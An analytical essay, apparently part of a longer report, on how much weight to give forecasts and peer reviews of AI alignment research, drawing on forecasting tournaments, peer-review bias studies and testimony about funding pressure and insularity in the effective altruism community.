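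It is unclear how hard the participants tried to persuade each other. One commented under Carlsmith's post that "barely any arguing happened" in their subgroup, and that most superforecasters had not studied the arguments in depth. Another complained of having to reword the same scepticism for around sixty questions about how humanity might end, and felt that the questions encouraged people to take the risks seriously. The first complaint suggests that more discussion might have raised the superforecasters' estimates, while the second suggests that the format had already raised them.

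Other good forecasters have disagreed with the tournament's superforecasters. Readers of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* compared the results with the much higher estimates of Samotsvety, a forecasting group. One reader guessed that Samotsvety's members had spent longer on the subject and knew more about the technology, but warned that the two groups had answered different questions. Samotsvety is also a less independent check because Lifland is a member.

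The institute reviewed the tournament's shorter-term questions that now have answers in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). The experts had expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters in 2035. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. That is a reason to trust the superforecasters' timelines less, but their low estimates of extinction risk may depend more on how well they think people will cope with powerful AI, which a mathematics competition does not test.

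### Eight weeks of argument between believers and sceptics

The institute's next study addressed the complaint that there had been no debate. It brought together 22 people with strong, opposing views about AI risk and gave them eight weeks to work out why they disagreed. All the "concerned" participants were experts in the field, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters. They considered whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover, such as the population falling below a million for a million years.

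Neither group moved far. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) reports final medians of 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptics. The groups still differed by a factor of more than 150 after spending weeks on each other's arguments, so the gap is hard to explain by the sceptics never having heard the case.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. The two groups often differed on which questions mattered most to them. By their own predictions, even one of the best cruxes they found would close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. If those predictions are right, both groups could watch the same events until 2030 and still disagree almost as much. The study later went through ordinary peer review, and *Risk Analysis* published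 it as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025).

The two groups' estimates were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, large falls in population and very low well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Most of the sceptics did not think AI was harmless, but they expected change to be slower and thought people would have time to respond before it became a catastrophe.

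## What a review shows when the reviewer is close to the author

A dozen people from different camps answered the same questions about Carlsmith's report, but readers usually have only one or two reviews of a piece of work and know a little about who wrote them. How much praise from an insider or an outsider should change their minds depends on how often the same reviewer would have praised a bad paper.

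### What praise and criticism are worth

Suppose half of the papers in a field are good, and an insider praises 90% of the good papers and 60% of the bad ones, perhaps because she likes the authors or shares their views. Suppose also that an outsider praises 50% of the good papers and 10% of the bad ones.

Out of 100 good papers and 100 bad ones, the insider praises 90 good and 60 bad. A paper she praises therefore has a 90 in 150 chance of being good, or 60%. The outsider praises 50 good papers and 10 bad ones, so his praise raises the chance to 50 in 60, or 83%. For criticism, the insider's verdict matters more. She criticises 10 good papers and 40 bad ones, so her criticism lowers the chance to 20%. He criticises 50 good papers and 90 bad ones, so his lowers it only to 36%.

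| Verdict | How often, if the paper is good | How often, if it is bad | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the paper is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider praises | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Outsider praises | 50% | 10% | 5 | 83% |
| Insider criticises | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 20% |
| Outsider criticises | 50% | 90% | 0.56 | 36% |

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a verdict is if the paper is good than if it is bad. A reader multiplies her odds that the paper is good by this ratio. Here her odds start at 1 to 1, so the outsider's praise, which has a ratio of 5, raises them to 5 to 1, a probability of 83%. A ratio of 1 means the verdict is equally likely whether the paper is good or bad, so she should ignore it.

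An insider's criticism is stronger evidence than a stranger's, so MacAskill's critique of FDT counts for more, although as an academic philosopher he was also more likely than most insiders to dislike the theory. If MIRI was right that its 2016 reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not the work was good, their poor reviews were almost no evidence that it was bad.

If two reviewers judge a paper separately, the reader can multiply their ratios. If both the insider and the outsider praise the paper, the combined ratio is 7.5 and the chance that the paper is good is 88%. If the insider praises it and the outsider criticises it, the ratio is 0.83 and the chance is 45%, close to the 50% the reader started with. Reviewers who compare notes first, as Open Philanthropy's advisers did, provide less evidence than multiplying their ratios suggests.

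The example is unfair to many insiders, because the insider in it is lenient but knows no more than the outsider. Suppose instead that she understands the subject well enough to praise only 30% of the bad papers, and still praises 90% of the good ones. A reader who believed her verdicts would be right 80% of the time, compared with 70% for the outsider's. Anyone choosing between them therefore needs to know both how lenient the insider is and how much she knows.

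### Flaws that no insider notices

In a second illustrative example, three insiders review a body of work that contains 100 flaws. Twenty of the flaws lie in assumptions that all insiders share, so no insider notices them. Each reviewer independently catches 60% of the other 80. Together, the three miss about 5 of those 80 (80 × 0.4³) and all 20 of the shared flaws, which leaves about 25.

Suppose an outsider replaces one of the three insiders. He catches half of the 20 shared flaws but only 40% of the 80 ordinary ones, because he knows the subject less well. The three reviewers then miss 80 × 0.4² × 0.6 ≈ 8 ordinary flaws and 10 shared ones, about 18 in total. Insiders alone would miss at least 20, however many reviewed the paper.

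| Number of reviewers | Flaws left by insiders only | Flaws left if one reviewer is an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 58 |
| 2 | 33 | 29 |
| 3 | 25 | 18 |

On these figures, a single reviewer should be an insider, because an outsider misses too many ordinary flaws. An outsider becomes useful once other reviewers are catching those. A panel that replaces one of its three insiders with an outsider misses between two and three more ordinary flaws, so the change is worthwhile only if the outsider finds at least three flaws in the insiders' shared assumptions. An outsider who has no ties to the authors but holds the same assumptions finds none of these, which leaves about 28 flaws instead of 25. The change also falls slightly short if only five of the 100 flaws lie in shared assumptions.

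Real insiders miss less than the insiders in the table. For example, Garfinkel questioned Carlsmith's discussion of instrumental convergence before the outside philosophers did. But real insiders probably also overlap more in the ordinary flaws they miss, especially if they learned the subject from one another. That makes a third insider less useful than the table suggests. The table also counts every flaw equally, although a mistake in an assumption can undermine every conclusion that depends on it.

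Nobody knows the true percentages for alignment research, but several experiments and statistical studies of reviewers in other fields bear on whether closeness makes reviewers lenient, well informed or both.

### Checking a paper less carefully when it agrees with you

For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), the psychologist Mahoney invited 75 referees to review a paper about an experiment he had made up. All had reviewed for the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which promoted behaviourist psychology. The experiment was about whether rewarding children for an activity makes them less interested in it once the rewards stop. Some psychologists claimed it did, and behaviourists strongly denied it.

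Every referee got the same introduction and description of the methods. In one version, the results supported the behaviourists. In another, Mahoney swapped the labels on two curves in the graph, along with the matching data, so that the same pattern counted against the behaviourists. He received 67 reviews.

On a scale from 0 to 6, referees who saw the agreeable results rated the methods at 4.2 on average, and those who saw the disagreeable results rated the identical methods at 2.4. The first group's average recommendation on publication was 3.2, roughly acceptance with moderate revisions, and the second group's was 1.8, between major revisions and rejection.

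Mahoney had also made a mistake that turned out to be useful. His methods section split eight children into three equal groups, and his results table listed twelve children. Only 3 of the 12 referees (25%) who saw agreeable results noticed, compared with 10 of the 14 (71%) who saw disagreeable ones.

The groups were small, and Mahoney inferred what the referees believed from the journal they reviewed for. He had no comparison group of referees from the opposing school. But a general preference for clear findings cannot explain the gap, because the two versions reported equally clear effects in opposite directions.

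Another group of referees saw no results, and they recommended publication about as strongly as those who saw results they agreed with. An editor could therefore ask referees to judge an experiment's methods before they see the results. This is harder with a philosophy paper, because the argument usually reveals the conclusion.

Later experiments tested whether reviewers also prefer studies that find an effect to studies that find none. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises one in which 210 reviewers for two medical journals read one of two versions of a clinical trial report. They found more errors in the version that reported no difference between treatments, and gave the version with a positive finding higher marks for methods. Discover Magazine's *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results* describes a more recent field experiment in psychology that also found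 a preference for positive findings, but the effect was not huge and was smaller than in most earlier experiments. A large modern study might likewise find a smaller gap than Mahoney did.

### When distrust is reasonable

A referee can be fair and still be suspicious of an unwelcome result. Suppose half of all studies of a question are sound and give the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half are flawed and give either answer at random. A referee who is already 90% sure of the answer should put the chance that a study is flawed at 38% if it agrees with her and 74% if it disagrees. It makes sense for her to spend more time looking for mistakes in a study that disagrees.

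The same reasoning applies to philosophy, perhaps with more force, because referees have no data to fall back on. Every argument of any length has gaps. A reader who trusts the author, or finds the conclusion plausible, will treat a gap as something to fix in revision, while a sceptical reader will see it as a reason to reject the paper. Neither has to be careless or dishonest, and no formula determines how much charity a submission deserves.

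The philosopher Jason Stanley has pointed out that three of the four most prestigious philosophy journals rejected the paper that grew into his book *Knowledge and Practical Interests*, which later became one of the most cited works in those same journals. The referees had only a manuscript, whereas later readers knew that Oxford University Press had published the book and that many philosophers were discussing it. Stanley may also have improved the work in between. The rejections alone therefore don't show that the referees were incompetent.

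Readers of the AI Alignment Forum see the author's name and the post's score before they begin reading, and both are evidence of quality. But if a reader trusts a post because the community admires its author, the reader's praise partly repeats what the community already thought, and treating it as an independent opinion counts the author's reputation twice.

Reasonable distrust also harms a field as a whole. If all its reviewers are 90% sure of the same answer, they will all look hardest at the papers that reject it, and mistakes in the papers that support it will survive. Charity toward a paper also doesn't excuse a referee for missing a basic arithmetic error, such as treating eight as divisible by three.

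### Friendship or a shared school of thought

Mahoney chose his referees for their beliefs. In ordinary reviewing, people who share beliefs often also know each other, so it is hard to tell whether they favor each other's work out of loyalty or because they agree with it. Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, tried to find out using 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* in 2011 and 2012.

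One study measured closeness by co-authorship. A reviewer who has written a paper with the author is one step away, a co-author of a co-author is two steps away, and so on. On a scale from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept), reviewers gave about 0.11 points more for each step closer they were to the author.

*PLOS ONE* asks reviewers to judge only whether a study is scientifically valid, not whether it is new or important, so differing views of what is interesting should matter less there than at most journals. The pattern also extended beyond friends. Reviewers two steps away from an author were more favourable than those further off, although neither group had much to gain from doing the author a favour. Teplitskiy and colleagues concluded that reviewers close to an author often belong to the same "school of thought", with similar views on contested questions of theory and method.

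A journal that excludes an author's friends and recent co-authors from reviewing may remove only part of the problem. Teplitskiy and colleagues recommend drawing reviewers from different professional networks.

Their evidence is weaker on whether close or distant reviewers were right. They had no separate measure of the manuscripts' quality, so close reviewers may have been too generous, or distant ones too harsh. They also didn't assign reviewers at random, so some of the pattern could reflect which manuscripts went to which reviewers. The journal *Research Policy* published a later version as *The sociology of scientific validity*.

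Teplitskiy and colleagues also describe earlier research on people who share an employer. In a Swedish competition for postdoctoral fellowships in medicine, reviewers gave applicants from their own institution an extra 0.22 points on a scale from 0 to 4. In economics, however, articles whose authors shared an institution with the editor who published them received about four more citations on average than other articles. Perhaps editors used their connections to attract strong papers, as the economists who studied this had predicted.

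### Biased reviewers who know more

The economist Danielle Li studied the committees of scientists who score grant applications at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), she concluded that reviewers are both more biased and better informed about projects in their own area.

Li's method, described in her draft *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), depends on the distinction between permanent and temporary committee members. Permanent members serve four-year terms and have more influence, though the two groups have similar scientific qualifications. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. She then compared applicants cited by the same total number of members but by different numbers of permanent members. If the split between permanent and temporary members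 is unrelated to an applicant's quality, any difference in funding comes from being close to members with more influence.

To find out whether committees chose well, Li also needed to know how good the rejected projects were. Researchers often apply to the NIH with nearly finished work and publish it even if they don't get the grant. She matched the titles of almost 100,000 applications to the applicants' later papers, and measured quality by citations to those papers.

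A reviewer's bias in favour of a field helps all its applicants, whether their projects are good or bad. A reviewer's knowledge of the field helps the good projects and hurts the bad ones, because a specialist is harder to fool. Li found both patterns. According to Teplitskiy and colleagues' account of her published article, each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the chance of a grant by 2.2%. Her draft had put the figure at 3.1%.

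Li's draft also includes a model of when a committee should listen to a biased reviewer. Let *U* be the value to the committee of rejecting an application and using the money elsewhere. An unbiased reviewer recommends an application if he expects its quality to exceed *U*. A reviewer who gains a personal benefit *B* whenever his own area gets funding recommends an application in that area if he expects its quality to exceed *U* − *B*. If *B* is small, his recommendation is useful because he rejects the projects he knows to be poor. If *B* is large enough, he would recommend so much weak work that the committee does better to ignore him and fund nothing in his area.

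At the NIH, closely linked reviewers' knowledge improved funding decisions slightly more than their bias harmed them. Excluding these reviewers would have lowered the average quality of funded projects by around 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017). Li calls the advantage weak and warns that a clubby field may put off newcomers even if its committees choose well, an effect her estimate leaves out.

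Li's result is a serious objection to replacing insiders entirely with outsiders, but it only supports using insiders who know the subject. A reviewer who has cited an applicant's work has that knowledge, but need not be the applicant's friend or have the same employer. Reviewers knew more because they worked on similar problems, and Li offers no evidence that friendship adds to that knowledge.

### Specialists who were harder on their own subject

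In Li's and Teplitskiy's data, closer reviewers were more favourable. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found the opposite in an experiment at a US medical school. They recruited 142 researchers to evaluate 150 short research proposals on endocrine-related disease and randomly assigned 15 to each, which gave 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was evaluating them.

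Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. The difference between the closest and the most distant proposals was 1.1 points on a ten-point scale. Evaluators were assigned to proposals at random, so differences in proposal quality between subjects cannot explain this. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more problems in work they understand, and that the pattern doesn't fit evaluators protecting their private interests.

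The studies may be compatible, because "close" means something different in each. Boudreau and colleagues hid the authors' names and measured overlap in subject matter. Teplitskiy and colleagues measured professional connections, which tend to go with shared opinions. The same reviewer may well be stricter with a paper because she knows its subject and more lenient with it because she agrees with its approach.

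Knowing a subject doesn't always make a reviewer severe. In Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI, the advisers who worked on AI safety harshly criticized MIRI's agenda, but a specialist praised the HOL paper.

Boudreau and colleagues also found that evaluators marked down the most novel proposals, by about as much as they marked down those close to their own expertise, though a little novelty raised a proposal's score. This fits MIRI's complaint that reviewers undervalue problems outside the established subfields. But the experimenters could not assign novelty at random and never observed how good the proposals were, and they admit that very novel ideas may be worse on average. Their evaluators all came from one institution and judged brief proposals instead of finished papers, so the size of both effects could differ elsewhere.

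### How often two committees disagree

To tell whether a disagreement comes from the difference between insiders and outsiders, we need to know how often two similar groups of reviewers disagree. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has tested this twice. In 2014, the conference chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 170 of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes that experiment. The 2021 chairs repeated it on a larger scale, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) is their report.

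The conference organizers picked a tenth of the papers at random and assigned each one to two separate committees of reviewers, who did not know about the experiment. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 of the 882 papers in the analysis, or 23%. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35%.

When one committee accepted a paper, the other accepted it 49.4% of the time, compared with 14.9% when the first rejected it. The second committee was therefore about 3.3 times as likely to accept a paper if the first had accepted it. This ratio measures how well the committees predict each other's decisions. It doesn't directly measure quality, but it gives an idea of how noisy even several careful reviews can be. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous, but the two reached opposite decisions.

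The committees agreed even less about the best work. One chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions.

Of the answers from people who had overseen the disputed papers, 48% were that the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other missed. Authors, who are closest to the work, were no better at judging it. In a related survey, co-authors disagreed about which of their joint papers was better about a third of the time.

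The experiment was itself flawed, because the authors knew about both copies and some put more effort into answering the reviewers who seemed more favourable. This may have increased the disagreement, but the experiment was large and its results were close to those of 2014.

If one insider and one outsider disagree about a paper, that is weak evidence that their affiliations caused the disagreement, because reviewers from the same group can disagree too. Two outsiders disagreed about MIRI's paper on delayed answers, and another causal decision theorist might have judged the FDT manuscript differently from Schwarz.

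Agreement between reviewers can also mislead. Both NeurIPS committees came from the same field, so the experiment could not reveal a mistake that the whole field makes. Mahoney, whose referees agreed poorly with each other, warned in 1977 against simply training referees to agree, since they might agree perfectly by sharing the same biases.

Mixed panels have a drawback too. Smith, Kennard and colleagues (2025), in *How Values and Uncertainty Shape Scientific Advance in Peer Review*, found that reviewers with varied viewpoints make editors less certain about a paper, and that editors respond by siding with the most negative reviewer. Suppose an editor accepts only papers that both reviewers praise, and the reviewers judge independently. With two lenient insiders from the first example, she accepts 81% of the good papers and 36% of the bad ones. With one lenient insider and the outsider, she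 accepts 45% of the good and 6% of the bad. Replacing an insider with the outsider keeps out most of the bad papers she would have accepted, but also nearly half of the good ones. A funder who can read the outsider's reasons and overrule him doesn't have to accept that loss.

### How far this applies to alignment research

None of these researchers studied alignment. The NeurIPS result applies best to it, because alignment researchers submit papers to machine learning conferences, where the same kind of committee reviews their work. A single rejection there shouldn't worry them much.

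Mahoney's experiment is the closest parallel to the worry about shared beliefs. His referees belonged to a school with its own journal and a doctrine under attack, and they missed an arithmetical error in a paper that supported their views. Alignment researchers have no obvious protection against the same habit of overlooking errors in papers they agree with, and neither do causal decision theorists refereeing a paper on FDT. Nobody knows how strong the habit is in either group.

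Li's finding about the balance between reviewers' knowledge and their bias matters most for choosing reviewers, but it applies least well to alignment research. She could measure quality because thousands of biomedical researchers cite each other's results. In alignment research, many of the citations come from the community whose judgement is in question, and nobody can yet check whether an idea from Agent Foundations will make an advanced AI system safer. Insiders' knowledge could be a larger advantage than at the NIH because few outsiders know the subject, but their bias could also be larger because the field is small and its members have strong convictions.

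The field's small size also makes it harder for journals to avoid reviewers who are close to the author. A neuroscience editor can find a qualified reviewer several steps away from almost any author. An editor handling a paper on logical induction would probably find only the authors' colleagues and mathematicians who have never thought about the problem, and should ask one of each.

None of the studies tested what happens when the same funder pays both the author and the reviewer, which is one of the ties that people in alignment research worry about.

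## Testimony and field studies on a close-knit research community

Nobody has run an experiment on whether alignment researchers judge work more leniently when their own funder supports it. Most of the evidence comes from people who have worked in the field or studied it. Some describe pressure they felt, while others infer it from who gets grants and who keeps quiet. Critics often mix both kinds of evidence with dislike of the community, so it helps to separate the three.

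### Twenty reviewers and twenty-eight drafts

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp criticise their own field, the study of existential risk, which covers AI and other possible global catastrophes. One of them worked at FHI and the other at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They argue that the field's methods are not yet fit for purpose and may increase the danger. Their proposals include precise definitions, better tools for assessing risk, room for people with different values, and more attention to the harm that exceptional measures against a catastrophe could do.

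When the paper came out, Carla Zoe Cremer described on the EA Forum how hard it had been to write. She and Luke Kemp were publishing version 28. More than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because she and Kemp expected them to be sceptical. She wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it, and that some reviewers, often senior scholars, had tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. These reviewers had said in private that criticising central figures in effective altruism could cost researchers their funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Other people thanked Cremer and Kemp privately but said they would not dare to write such a paper.

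Cremer heard these warnings herself, so her post is first-hand evidence that senior people were afraid. It doesn't show that their fear was justified, as she acknowledged: "We don't know if these concerns are warranted." Keeping the reviewers' names private protected them, but it means nobody else can ask for their accounts.

Her claim about bias is weaker. She wrote that the best predictor of how badly reviewers reacted was how strongly they identified with effective altruism. But she and Kemp had picked half of the reviewers for their likely scepticism. If most of those were committed effective altruists, the pattern could come from that selection. Committed members also had the most reason to disagree with a paper that attacked their approach. Cremer thought that some complaints about rigour were really about friendship and membership. She may have been right, since Mahoney's referees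 also marked down methods when they disliked the results, but someone would have to compare the reviewers' specific objections with the paper's text to show it.

### Would Open Philanthropy have cut anyone off?

A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, who was about to start work at Open Philanthropy, thought the senior scholars' fears were unfounded. He said FHI had dozens of researchers and a steady flow of grants, and he could not imagine Open Philanthropy ending its funding over one paper. He could find no Open Philanthropy grants to the Cambridge centre, so he saw no funding for it to lose. He had spent years around the movement's leaders and had looked for proof that they punished critics, but had never found any.

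His new job gave him a reason to think well of Open Philanthropy, and he admitted that he was more trusting than most people. But he also reported, though it didn't help his case, that he had seen important people answer good criticism with weak arguments, and opportunities lost because people worried too much about possible criticism. He was angry that reviewers had said the authors had bad intentions.

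He also distinguished support for writing the paper from support for its arguments. The authors had asked sceptics to review the draft, and some of what they described was sceptics reviewing it. That is a fair point about the reviewers who called the argument wrong, but it doesn't apply to those who wanted to stop publication.

Cremer largely agreed with him about Open Philanthropy. She and Kemp had asked the senior scholars for evidence and found their answers unconvincing, and her own dealings with its staff suggested that they would not retaliate. She was worried because people with influence over junior researchers' jobs and funding believed otherwise and acted on that belief. Another commenter guessed that a manager might mention funding as a gentler way of telling a junior colleague that her work was poor, but had no evidence that anyone had done so here.

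### Fear without a threat

A funder can discourage criticism without threatening anyone. Suppose a researcher believes there is a 5% chance that a funder will drop her if she publishes a harsh critique. If one funder pays her whole salary, she has a 5% chance of losing all of it. If five funders each pay a fifth and decide separately, she has a 23% chance of losing at least one of them, but only about a one in three million chance of losing them all. Her expected loss is 5% of her salary in both cases, but far more people can survive losing a fifth of their income than losing all of it.

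Cremer wanted to break up the large funding bodies and make organisations less dependent on money from effective altruism and technology billionaires. The calculation supports her only if the new funders decide independently. If all five consult the same advisers, the researcher again faces close to a 5% chance of losing everything.

A research director has even more reason for caution. If 20 people depend on the same grant, a 5% risk of losing it means an expected loss of one job, while most of the credit for a bold paper goes to its authors. The director may talk them out of it even though they would have taken the risk. The funder then never hears about the paper and can truthfully say it has never punished a critic.

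The claim that relying on effective altruist money silences critics is hard to test, because researchers might publish few harsh critiques out of fear or because they agree with the work. Some recipients of this money plainly were not silenced, including Thorstad, the most sceptical reviewer of Carlsmith's report. But anyone who was silenced would be missing from a list of critics, so such examples cannot show how many people were. A better test would compare what researchers publish before and after they get a permanent job or a second source of income.

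### Seniority and shared values mistaken for expertise

In early 2023, about ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, anonymously published a critique of more than 20,000 words. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had recently collapsed, along with a major funder of effective altruism, but they said they had begun discussing the critique the previous summer and had mostly finished it before the collapse.

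They argued that effective altruists confuse seniority and "value-alignment" with expertise. In principle, a value-aligned person is anyone who wants to do the most good, but they said that in practice the term means someone who accepts a package of views, including utilitarian ethics, a focus on the distant future, rationalist habits of reasoning, and a particular approach to existential risk. Grant-makers and employers then prefer inexperienced people who hold these views to outside experts who do not. Since the people who get the jobs become the next senior figures, the views come to look like expert judgement.

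Some of this is testimony from the writers, who said they had repeatedly seen grant-makers dismiss scientific work because the people doing it were not value-aligned enough. Some had considered leaving the movement because other members would not listen to them about their own specialities. The writers admitted that they too could be resistant to experts.

Their claim about funding is mostly inference. They accepted that prominent funders were sincere in saying they welcomed disagreement, but doubted the promise because few strong critics seemed to get grants, grant-makers had similar backgrounds, and funders and leading researchers were often friends. They also cited what had happened to Cremer and Kemp, so their critique does not independently confirm Cremer's account. They did not count how many critics had applied for money, and without that count nobody can tell whether funders rejected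 critics more often than other applicants.

They drew a useful distinction between "shallow" and "deep" criticism. Effective altruists welcome shallow criticism, such as a proposal to rate a charity 12% higher. Deep criticism questions the movement's basic methods, leaders or donors, and someone who makes it is likely to be told that he has poor judgement. Their best example was an entry in a contest for criticism of effective altruism. Its pseudonymous writer warned about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, and won nothing. FTX's later collapse makes the warning look impressive, but the judges had to choose without knowing about it, and a contest that attracts many warnings will probably include some that come true.

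The writers drew their remedies from research on how groups reason. They wanted people from more disciplines and backgrounds, less deference to authority, and rotating leaders who mainly facilitate discussion. But a newcomer from another country or profession may have read the same books and accepted the same assumptions.

### How a guess becomes common knowledge

A doctoral student working on AI safety at FHI described how a false idea can spread without any pressure from funders. Somebody publishes a blog post that makes a claim feel plausible, and readers decide it is worth looking into. After hearing from all sides that it is worth looking into, people conclude that it is probably true. Others then build new work on it, without anyone having to defend the claim against a specialist who doubts it.

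He took the danger seriously, putting the chance that AI would kill everyone at more than 10%. His example was the belief that a sufficiently advanced AI trained to imitate humans would probably kill everyone. He thought this was wrong and knew of no peer-reviewed paper or academic book defending it. He had published a peer-reviewed argument that certain advanced AI systems trained by reward would very likely kill everyone under particular conditions. He took its acceptance for publication as evidence against the common excuse that outside reviewers would not understand.

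He also complained that the community had ignored a paper in which he said he had proved that one kind of agent could reach human-level intelligence without aiming to kill everyone. His Alignment Forum post about it had 22 upvotes and one comment. But readers could have had good reasons for passing over it. A popular reply disputed his description of the result, and he rejected that reply as plainly mistaken.

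The student's main argument for peer review was that nearly every discipline has adopted it, so outsiders should trust that it works. In the NeurIPS experiments, two committees often disagreed about the same paper, which suggests that he expected too much of peer review. His narrower advice is easier to accept. He thought researchers should read unreviewed ideas and try to turn the good ones into papers, while politicians and other decision-makers should wait for the papers.

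### A study of forums, forecasts and prizes

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, and four colleagues at Princeton examined the community from outside in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in the journal First Monday in 2024. An "epistemic culture" is roughly a group's shared way of deciding what counts as knowledge.

In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed explained that they began by looking at who had received grants from the FTX Future Fund, to find out who worked on AI safety. They then analysed four parts of the community: web forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Ahmed also mentioned interviews, but these seem to belong to a companion study of alignment researchers' daily work, which Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, listed as a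 separate project.

Ahmed and her colleagues concluded that several overlapping movements had merged into one community, in which recruitment and research support each other. They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and chooses a career in reducing the risks of AI. She takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers from the forums in her spare time. The community has shaped both her beliefs about AI and her choice of job, and she can now pass those beliefs on.

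On the podcast, Ahmed said that researchers posted work on the forums without peer review and quickly built on one another's posts because they thought the problem was urgent. Fellowships and boot camps gave newcomers contacts as well as training, and 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, directed them to jobs at AI companies and in government. Its advisers recommended working on problems that were important, solvable and neglected. Ahmed thought AI safety was no longer neglected, given how much money had come in.

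She found that money had also brought in people who did not share the community's ideas. Hendrix (2024) interviewed her and the editors of the journal issue in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. She told him that some computer science professors had used FTX money to buy themselves a term free from teaching, and thought of it as just another grant. She had also seen forum users advise each other not to mention that a project was connected with effective altruism. If this is common, readers will often not know about the connection and so cannot allow for it, but she gave no figure for how often it happened.

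The study is better evidence of how the community works than of whether its conclusions are wrong. Physicists also train students, recommend jobs to them and share a reading list. Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, so they could not show that alignment researchers are unusually closed. Co-authorship data suggest that researchers in AI ethics, a rival field that focuses on present-day harms, also write mostly with each other. Ahmed and her colleagues also started from a list of FTX grants, which made them likely to find people with ties to effective altruism.

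The study's own peer review was unusual. Jenna Burrell, who edited the special issue, told Hendrix that she had gathered papers about power in AI that had struggled to find a publisher, and that the contributors did the peer review "with each other". Her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, called the process "supportive" and was proud of it. Earlier reviewers had found some of the papers too negative about computer scientists or too quick to generalise, which he blamed on pressure within the field to avoid criticising it. MIRI had likewise said that established academics undervalued its work because it did not fit their fields. Both may have been right about the reviewers, but readers who distrust alignment researchers for reviewing their friends' work should be equally careful with a study that sympathetic critics reviewed.

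### Why academics kept their distance

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a 2025 article in the magazine Transformer, gives university researchers' side. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told the magazine that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared their reaction to the suspicion people feel toward someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Neither had done a survey, and both were describing computer scientists, so the same may not hold for philosophers. But people who feel that someone is trying to convert them may stay away without reading the arguments. Open Philanthropy made a similar guess about MIRI in 2016.

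Alignment researchers also kept their distance from academics. In a 2023 LessWrong post, Krueger listed the reasons that people outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. His list did not include unfair treatment by reviewers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, gave Transformer a more defensible reason, which was that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a very long time in AI.

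Familiarity also saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a small team, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. This choice is reasonable for a busy person with little money. But if everybody makes it, a newcomer with an unfamiliar view must first find someone willing to do the extra work of vetting her.

The magazine argues that this leads too many people to work on too few ideas. Its main example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network produces its answers by examining its internal parts. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for it misguided and blamed the leaders of the AI company Anthropic and the grant-makers associated with them. Some specialists in language processing complained that newcomers ignored mainstream venues and so reinvented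 existing methods. Anyone can check that complaint by comparing a new method with older papers. Hendrycks's is harder to check, because so many researchers may have chosen the subject because funders liked it, because it looked promising, or both. Google DeepMind cut back some of its work on mechanistic interpretability the week the article appeared, so at least one leading laboratory was willing to change direction.

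Employers can discourage researchers in the same way as funders. A former OpenAI employee described a large internal process in which policy, communications and legal staff checked papers, mostly for anything that might look bad. He said it affected which projects people started, since few wanted to spend months on work they might not be allowed to publish. A former researcher there also said that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. So alignment researchers may feel pressure to emphasise risks if they depend on a worried donor, and to play them down if they work at an AI company.

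### Apes, chatbots and overlapping authors

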